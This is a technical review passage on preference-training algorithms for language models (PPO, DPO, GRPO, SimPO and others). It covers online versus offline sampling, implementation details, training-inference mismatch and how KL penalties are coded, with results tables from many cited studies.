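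On all four datasets, covering summarization, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, the online policy reached a higher peak win rate. It also generally won more often at the same KL from the starting model. The researchers had tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning can't explain the result. They then tested five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
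|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Offline training on an online run's data, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on the chat dataset |
| The offline responses are too poor | Offline training on pairs from the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at judging pairs | Comparison of judging accuracy and win rate | Little correlation |
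| The loss contrasts two responses | SFT on the winning response alone | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Policies of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank, but slowly |

In the first test, training on the online run's data in their original order reproduces that run because every update is the same. Shuffling the data removed most of the advantage, even though the responses and their labels stayed the same. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data only need to be roughly up to date. The advantage seems to depend on each pair showing responses the policy is likely to give at that point in training.

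This fits the analysis of displacement. When DPO or IPO shifts probability to responses outside a fixed dataset, nothing in the data can correct the shift. Online training samples those responses once they become common, and a judge can mark them as worse. In the three-response example, a few comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ would rule out the bad policy. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the dataset lost the most probability in offline training, but did not test whether this caused the lower win rates.

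Coverage may still explain part of the gap. With larger policies, offline training on the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three tasks, and with SFT on winning responses, it matched online training well. The experiments used T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and did not include PPO.

In the second test, the final online policy was much better than the starting model, but training the starting model on pairs of that policy's responses improved it little. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model.

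### When a model's own samples are worse

Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy samples were most useful when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. Tang and colleagues note, conversely, that online training has no clear advantage when the fixed dataset already contains the responses the reward model rates highest.

The starting model matters too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, using either the responses in UltraFeedback or responses sampled from the model itself. The same preference model labeled both sets. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round:

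| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback responses | After DPO on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on UltraFeedback responses, while Zephyr gained less than half as much and Phi-2 got worse. But after a first round on UltraFeedback responses, Zephyr gained more from a second round on its own responses, which raised its win rate to 33.3%, than from a second round on UltraFeedback responses, which raised it only to 23.8%.

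Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. They argue that a model first needs diverse responses that show it what people prefer, and only later gains more from its own high-quality responses. This is plausible, since a weak model learns little about good answers from comparing two poor ones. But if the stage is inferred from which data worked better, it can't also explain why that data worked better. The researchers therefore propose predicting the stage by estimating whether the model or the fixed dataset is closer to an ideal distribution of text.

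The result is consistent with the work of Tang and colleagues, who had fine-tuned their starting policy on the responses in the preference data, so even their offline pairs resembled the policy's own samples. Zephyr had not been fine-tuned this way, and its fixed dataset contained responses far better than it could write. Sun and colleagues also sampled new responses only once per round, whereas PPO samples throughout training.

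### DPO with new samples

If PPO leads because it trains on new samples, DPO should catch up when it trains on them too. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using GRPO rather than PPO as the reinforcement learning method. They varied how often DPO's response generator received the latest weights. They trained some models on mathematics, with a program to check the answers, and others on chat, with a reward model.

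| Method | Generator updated | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Training DPO online with new samples raised its accuracy by five points in mathematics and its win rate by thirty points in chat. In mathematics, online DPO and GRPO then differed by less than the standard error. In chat, online DPO led GRPO on some tests, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4.

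In mathematics, DPO again did not need samples from the latest model. It did as well with a generator up to 100 steps out of date (58.9%), although the same delay made chat training unstable. The chosen responses also kept most of their probability during mathematics training, and adding an SFT term to maintain that probability did not help. This supports the idea that new samples prevent harmful displacement, at least on that task.

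These results make it less likely that iterative DPO failed on code because of its loss. DPO can learn well from a program that checks answers if it keeps receiving new attempts. Mathematics and code may still differ, though, and nobody appears to have repeated the code experiment with fully online DPO.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) included PPO itself in a much larger comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They tested seventeen algorithms on summarization and dialogue, in more than 3,500 runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They gave every algorithm the same amount of compute and tried three values for each of three settings. An online version of DPO finished among the best methods, but PPO did not. The other top methods included IPO, GRPO, best-of-$n$ and REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method simpler than PPO.

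GRPO and REINFORCE did well, so PPO's absence from the top group can't be a failure of reinforcement learning in general. Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO restrains its updates too much, because it both limits each step and penalizes distance from the starting model. Alternatively, three values per setting may have been too few for PPO. The search did not focus on batch size or advantage normalization, which had greatly changed PPO's results on code.

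Small differences in their win rates are also weak evidence that one model is better. The judge was right about 70% of the time, so a model that is truly better on 60% of prompts would appear to win only 54%. With 200 prompts per comparison, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

### Which disagreements remain

Two comparisons from 2026 show how much the answer depends on the evaluation. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the same code and data for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K's test problems and DPO scored 49.1%. DPO's pairs came from the model's own answers, so starting with on-policy data did not make up for the lack of new samples. But on MATH, a harder set of problems that the models had not trained on, five methods, including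 these two, scored within 0.54 points of one another.

Li attributes much of the GSM8K gap to answer format. Strict marking counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error. One untrained model scored 62.9% with lenient marking but 10.7% with strict marking, so a method can gain many points under strict marking without reasoning any better. The study ran no online method on its larger models, and the ranking of the offline methods changed with model size.

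*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared PPO with DPO on eight kinds of task. PPO averaged 4.94 and DPO 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, but DPO led 6.45 to 6.23 on Llama-3.2-3B, and the two nearly tied on a third model (7.37 and 7.39). The first two models had scored 4.84 and 6.33 before preference training, so neither method changed their scores by more than 0.14 points. These rankings are therefore weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

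Tuning decides the result most clearly on code, where PPO went from far below DPO to far above it. Data explain most of DPO's poor safety results and its large gains from online training, and probably contribute to its good results in *Tulu 3*. Differences in evaluation explain some of the smaller reversals, such as GRPO losing to online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but beating it on Arena-Hard. These factors don't explain the modest lead that Ivison and colleagues found for PPO with identical preference data. However, PPO also trains on new samples that DPO never sees, so even this lead may not come from the loss function.

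A fair comparison of PPO and DPO depends on what researchers want to learn. To learn which loss is better, they would need to give both methods the same starting model and prompts, sample new responses equally often, and label them with the same reward model. To learn which method makes better use of a fixed set of human judgments, they should let PPO sample as usual and count the extra computation against it. Both tests need equal tuning budgets, several random seeds and more than one judge.

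Using equal KL weights does not by itself make the methods comparable. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used 0.1 as both DPO's $\beta$ and the KL weight in PPO and GRPO. When each pair is labeled only once, DPO's loss has no finite optimum at any $\beta$, so the same value can leave the policies at very different distances from the reference model. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing win rates at equal measured KL. No published comparison of PPO and DPO appears to meet all these conditions on a large recent model.

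## How much do results depend on implementation details rather than on the loss?

Where researchers have measured both, implementation details often change results as much as the choice of loss does, and sometimes much more. In the programming experiments by Xu and colleagues, for example, normalizing PPO's advantages more than doubled its pass rate on introductory problems. But researchers have measured few of these details separately. A comparison that finds no difference between losses may also be too small to detect one.

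### A precedent from simulated robots

PPO began as a simpler replacement for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which explicitly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine changes in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. The code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, for instance, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. They trained both algorithms, with and without such changes, to control three simulated robots. These are the average rewards, each from at least 80 trained agents:

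| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code changes (standard) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them (standard) | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO outscored standard TRPO by 220 to 501 points. Without its code changes, PPO led by at most 99 points, and it trailed TRPO on Walker2d. Most of PPO's advantage therefore came from the code changes. The algorithm still mattered on Humanoid, where TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both had code changes. This comparison somewhat favors TRPO, because the researchers searched for its best combination of changes but used PPO's standard one.

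Clipping, the rule that distinguishes PPO from TRPO, mattered less than commonly thought. PPO with the code changes but no clipping scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three robots, beating PPO with clipping but no code changes on each. Clipping can't stop a single large step from moving a probability past the limit, and in these runs the largest changes in probability consistently exceeded it.

### What it took to reproduce RLHF

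Language models add further implementation details. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models wrote better summaries, as in the original, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The paper lists 25 details of the pipeline, several of which concern how a response ends.

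A model ends a response with an end-of-text token. Training code pads short responses to a common length and leaves the padding tokens out of the loss. Many codebases also use the end-of-text token for padding, so they leave the real end of each response out of the loss too, and the model often fails to learn when to stop.

The reward model also depends on the end-of-text token. Its training loss applies only to the score at that token, so its scores at other positions are meaningless. In one example, the final score was 0.65, while most of the earlier ones were around −5. A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-text token and therefore no valid score, so the code gives it a fixed score of −1.

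That constant makes reward normalization important. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing in the RLHF derivation, but in this code it would change how complete responses compare with truncated ones. If complete summaries typically scored −5, the policy would get a higher reward by never finishing. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in shifting the rewards so that human-written summaries average zero. Even then, −1 is not always a penalty, since their 6.9B reward model gave one complete summary from an SFT model a score of −3.4.

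PPO's updates also depend on how the value model is initialized and whether dropout is on. The value model predicts, at each token, the reward that the finished response will receive, and its early predictions are better if it starts as a copy of the reward model. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise the same policy assigns the same response a different probability each time, and PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed.

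These explanations are convincing, but Huang and colleagues tested only one of the PPO details, reward whitening, by training with and without it. Whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but at equal lengths the two versions did about equally well. The case for the other details rests mostly on reasoning and earlier code.

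The random seed also mattered. The researchers trained each model with four seeds and otherwise identical settings. Two of the 1B runs drifted to KLs of about 50 and 85 and scored higher on the RLHF objective than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to run words together without spaces.

### Twenty versions of DPO

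Comparing losses fairly requires holding all such details fixed. Li implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and reports about 240 training runs, which test eight main algorithms and 20 versions of DPO, including the original. For the DPO comparison, each version trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K with five seeds. These are some of the results:

| Version | Average accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
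|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but that threshold is too lenient for 19 comparisons. If every version were as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. At this threshold, no version was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

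This does not show that the other versions are equally good. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but that can't be right, because ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant. Differences of several points could easily have gone undetected. ORPO's lead, if real, may come from the SFT term in its loss, since plain SFT beat every offline preference method in the main comparison at this size.

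### Seeds that changed nothing

A bug in Li's code makes these statistics harder to interpret. The code passed each run's seed to most of the software, but not to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data. That component defaults to a seed of zero, so every run trained on the same data in the same order. Since the runs also started from the same pretrained weights, supposedly independent runs were identical. For example, DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

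Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, so the original data order had inflated both scores. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same. In the corrected runs, every IPO run beat every DPO run, by 3.2 points on average. This is weak evidence that the choice of loss matters somewhat, since each method had only three seeds.

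In 12 of the 20 versions compared, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, which suggests that the bug affected them too. Yet Li reports some variation in accuracy for every version, but identical models tested without random sampling should score the same. It is therefore unclear how many independent runs the significance tests include. The evidence for SimPO's large deficit is stronger, because the deficit also appeared in the corrected runs. Li did not rerun the 7B models.

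### SimPO's practical changes

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Neither change follows from the DPO derivation, in which the reference model and the total log-probability both come from the formula for the RLHF optimum. The reasons are practical. Without a reference model, training needs less memory and less computation. In Li's 1.5B runs, SimPO took 14 minutes and DPO took 20.

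Dropping the reference model also makes length normalization more necessary. In DPO, a long response has a low probability under both the policy and the reference model, so much of the effect of length cancels. Without the reference model, long responses would score worse unless the log-probability were divided by length. In the earlier example of a 100-token and a 50-token response, the longer one has the lower total log-probability but the higher average per token (−0.105 against −0.163).

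Averaging log-probabilities over tokens changes the scale of the loss, so a $\beta$ that suits DPO may not suit SimPO. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for both, with $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. At these values, a pair reaches SimPO's target margin only when the chosen response's average log-probability is 5 nats above the rejected one's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. The weight on a pair's gradient falls only from 0.62 when the averages are equal to 0.60 when the chosen response's is 1 nat higher. SimPO therefore continues to widen the gap between responses that are already well separated, and its loss has no reference model to limit this. Its poor result at 1.5B may be due as much to these settings as to the loss itself. *Tulu 3* found that the results of length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model, varied by more than ten points depending on the settings.

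### The ranking changes with size and with marking

The main comparison trained models of four sizes on GSM8K. This table shows their accuracy on its test problems under strict marking, which requires the right answer in the right format:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
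| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO variant | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

Under strict marking, SimPO is the worst of these methods up to 3B and the best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the marking rule is at least as important. Under lenient marking, DPO leads SimPO at 7B by 85.0% to 81.0%, and SimPO drops to fourth of the five trained models. SimPO oddly scores lower under lenient marking than under strict marking, probably because the lenient rule sometimes picked out the wrong number from its responses. At 3B, SFT and DPO raised the strict score slightly but lowered the lenient score from 62.9% to 44.3% and 42.9% respectively.

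The 7B models also differed in using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. LoRA made little difference at 3B, where SFT scored 18.0% with it and 18.4% without it, but strict scores at 3B were so low that this is weak evidence about its effect at 7B.

At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the methods are effectively tied on it. On three general benchmarks the spread was 0.47 points, and no method moved the average more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's. Similar scores on tasks that training barely affects can't show that the methods are equally good. All the runs used one model family and trained on GSM8K's 7,473 problems, so the results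 don't show how the methods would compare after broader training.

### When the generation and training software disagree

Unlike offline DPO, reinforcement learning usually involves one program, such as vLLM, to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If each token's log-probability differs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total over 8,192 tokens typically differs by about 0.9, which is a factor of 2.5 in probability.

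The policy gradient assumes that responses come from the policy being trained. In practice, the generator samples them from its version of the policy, $\mu$, while the trainer computes gradients for its own version, $\pi$. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's gradient by $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. This ratio can become very large for long responses, so developers usually compute it per token and cap it, which leaves some bias.

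The best evidence that the mismatch does harm comes from an experiment that removed it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a generator, VeXact, whose log-probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE, changing only the generator (vLLM or VeXact). After step 280, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with vLLM but kept rising with VeXact, reaching 0.753. Final scores on AIME competition problems were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

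GRPO also failed with vLLM, on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Its update compares each token's current probability with its probability when sampled, and the code can get the second number in two ways:

- The trainer can recompute it. This ignores the fact that another program chose the tokens, and it distorted the loss differently for good and bad responses. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, and eventually to nearly zero.
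- The generator can report it. The number is then right, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the policy. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update. The reward fell to about 0.4.

With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Capping the importance ratios and discarding responses with a large total mismatch together came close to this. The pattern held with other seeds and with a small Llama model, though all the tasks were mathematical.

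### Repairs at the source

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch between the trainer's and the generator's probabilities to the number format. Most developers train in BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16 it is about 1.001, so rounding errors are roughly eight times smaller. They found that switching both the trainer and the generator to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable. They also point out that importance sampling corrects only the gradient, so the final model is still tuned to the trainer's probabilities, even though users get responses from the generator.

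FP16 may not be enough for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, so the generation and training programs run different parts of the network. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes Keep Routing, which records the experts used during generation and makes the trainer use the same ones. The developers found it crucial for stable training and have used it since a DeepSeek-V3 model from March 2025. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a similar method, Rollout Routing Replay.

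DeepSeek's Keep Sampling Mask addresses a mismatch between the generator's and trainer's probabilities that would exist even with perfect arithmetic. Generators often use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the remaining tokens hold 90% of the probability, a token with probability 0.45 is sampled with probability 0.5. The trainer normally includes every token, so it would use 0.45. Keep Sampling Mask records which tokens the generator discarded and makes the trainer discard them too. DeepSeek also ignores responses with below-average rewards if the current policy has moved too far from the probabilities the generator reported. The report gives no measurements of how much any of these repairs helps.

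### How much the corrections help

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do give measurements. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with GRPO and three seeds per method, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
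| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Uncapped importance ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Ratio capped at a fixed value | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop (ignores tokens with extreme ratios) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS (cap depends on the token's probability) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 barely helped. The best correction added only 1.3 to 3.8 points, a small gain, but this about tripled the benefit of reinforcement learning on the first two models and raised it even more on the third. CIS is the researchers' own method, and its lead over IcePop on the first two models is within the variation between seeds.

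CIS accounts for how the same disagreement between programs changes the ratio by very different amounts depending on the token's probability. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.99, and the odds of each are three times as high under the trainer as under the generator. The ratio is about 2.8 for the first token but only 1.02 for the second, so a fixed cap of 2 would affect only the first. CIS uses a cap of $1 + 2.3(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability, so the cap is 3.07 for the first token and 1.023 for the second.

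These corrections are also sensitive to implementation details. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the first model's average from 31.4% to 8.9%. CIS needs a minimum width for its cap because otherwise it cuts off ordinary rounding errors on near-certain tokens. Without that minimum, the average with CIS fell to 29.0%, below the result with no correction.

The right correction also depends on what causes the mismatch. Besides rounding, a common cause is stale weights, where the generator samples from an old copy of the policy. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separated the two causes by training Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. One generator stored numbers in 8 bits, and the other kept its initial weights throughout. Training with neither problem reached 46.5% accuracy.

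| Correction | 8-bit generator | Stale generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the part of the gradient that would push the policy toward or away from the generator regardless of which token the generator sampled. This worked best against rounding errors, which stay about the same size throughout training. The mismatch from stale weights is harder to correct because it grows with every update, and any error left in one update makes the next mismatch larger.

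## Does the KL penalty in training code match the KL penalty in the theory?

The KL penalty in training code often differs from the one in the theory. PPO's usual penalty matches the theory as long as the responses come from the current policy. GRPO's usual penalty, which many open-source projects copied, has the gradient of a different divergence. Two other ways of coding the penalty are worse because one has no effect on average and the other pushes the policy away from the reference model. GRPO's error makes little difference while the policy stays close to the reference model, which helps explain why models trained with GRPO turned out well.

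### Three estimates of the KL

The KL in the RLHF objective is an average over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to compute the average exactly, so developers estimate it from sampled responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the simplest estimate is noisy and can even be negative, although the true KL is never negative.

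In a 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*, John Schulman compared three estimates. Let $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled response or token $y$. Then

$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta$$

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL, so its expected value over the policy's samples equals the KL. k3 adds $\delta - 1$ to k1, and this term has an expected value of zero, so k3's expected value also equals the KL. k2 and k3 are never negative, but k2's expected value only approximates the KL.

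The extra term makes k3 far less noisy than k1 when the two models are close. Suppose there are two options and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the KL is 0.005, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.100 for k1 but only 0.0007 for k3. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3, so k3 is no longer less noisy.

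GRPO's developers chose k3 because it is an unbiased estimate of the KL. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unbiasedness is the wrong test. Training uses only the penalty's gradient, not its value, and a good estimate of the value can have a useless gradient.

### The two parts of the gradient

PPO usually subtracts $\beta$ times k1 from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds $\beta$ times k3 to the loss and differentiates it.

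The gradient of the average estimate $k$ has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla k\big]$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts, because changing the policy changes both which responses it samples and the estimate for each response. Putting the estimate in the reward contributes only the first part, while putting it in the loss contributes only the second, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed.

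Take the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 again, and let the parameter be the logit of the first option, meaning its score before the softmax. Raising the logit changes the log-probabilities of the two options at rates of 0.1 and −0.9. The true KL is 0.368, and its gradient is

$$0.9 \times 0.588 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-1.609) \times (-0.9) = 0.198$$

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive number lowers the logit and brings the policy back toward the reference model. The three estimates give:

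| Estimate | First option | Second option | Average | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the right gradient, where k1 is the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and k2 is half the square of k1. The gradient of the average k1 has two parts. The first comes from how the policy's parameters change which responses are sampled, and the second from how they change k1 itself. The second part is zero on average, so k1 in the reward can leave it out and still give the right gradient. But k1 in the loss keeps only the second part. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears when the code differentiates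 k1, leaving only random noise with an average of zero.

The derivative of k2 is the log-ratio times $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, the same term that k1 contributes to the gradient when it is used in the reward. k2 therefore gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though it is the only one of the estimates whose average is not the KL divergence.

Using k3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The policy already chooses the second option too rarely, and k3 makes it rarer still by penalizing it far more than the first. k1 avoids this because it can be negative, which turns the penalty on the second option into a bonus.

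When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient has the correct sign but is about twice the correct size. The gradient is 0.4, the difference between the policy's probability and the reference model's (0.9 − 0.5), which is the gradient of the forward KL.

### A different optimum

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss is common practice. Their examples are the open-source training projects TRL and Open Instruct, the pseudocode in the GRPO papers, and later work that borrowed from it. They consider this a bug, not a design choice, because k3's restraining effect in the loss comes entirely from the term $\delta - 1$, which was included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the strength of the penalty by the same constant.

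Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the reference model, so without a reward they lead to the same policy. With a reward, they don't. If each response is a single choice, k3 in the loss leads to

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three responses in the first section's example, the two optimal policies are:

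| Response | Reward | Reference | Reverse KL, $\beta = 1$ | Forward KL, $\beta = 1$ | Reverse KL, $\beta = 0.1$ | Forward KL, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.746 | over 0.9999 | 0.962 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.00003 | 0.029 |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.075 | below $10^{-9}$ | 0.010 |

At $\beta = 1$ the policies are similar. At $\beta = 0.1$ the intended reverse KL penalty reduces the worst response's probability to almost zero, while forward KL keeps it at 1%. This happens because a poor response's probability shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$ under reverse KL, but only about in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL.

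Tang and Munos confirmed the shift in a simulation with 100 options, where training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum. In one of their two language-model tests, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). The curve of reward against KL was much the same with k3 in the loss as with the correct gradient. They suggest that the model stayed so close to its starting point that the two divergences were nearly equal.

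The second setting was distillation, in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. The models started far apart. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

### The effect of a token on later tokens

The discussion so far has treated each response as a single choice, but real code computes the penalty token by token, which introduces a second error. An early token affects which later tokens the model is likely to write, and therefore how much KL the rest of the response will add. A penalty in the loss omits this effect because each token's term covers only that token.

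Suppose the policy and the reference model both start a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. They continue identically after A, but their continuations have a KL of 2 after B. The KL for the whole response is 1, and its gradient with respect to A's logit is −0.5, so gradient descent would reduce the KL by making A more likely. But a token-level loss has zero gradient at the first token, because the two models assign the same probabilities there.

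The remedy is to charge each token with the log-ratios of all the tokens from that point on:

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that follow it, so a KL penalty in PPO's reward automatically includes a token's effect on the KL at later tokens. In Tang and Munos's distillation test, accounting for later tokens reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss, and reducing the noise in the estimate helped further.

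The omission also limits the theory above. Liu and colleagues treated the whole response as one action when they proved that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward. Applied token by token, k2 in the loss gives the right gradient for each token's own KL but leaves out the KL of later tokens. Token-level k3 in the loss also does not follow the gradient of the forward KL for whole responses, because that would require sampling responses from the reference model, and the code samples them from the policy.

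### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They used RLOO with fresh samples for every update and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct gradient | Stable |
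| k1 in the loss | Noise only | Unstable in some Qwen runs and three of four Llama runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

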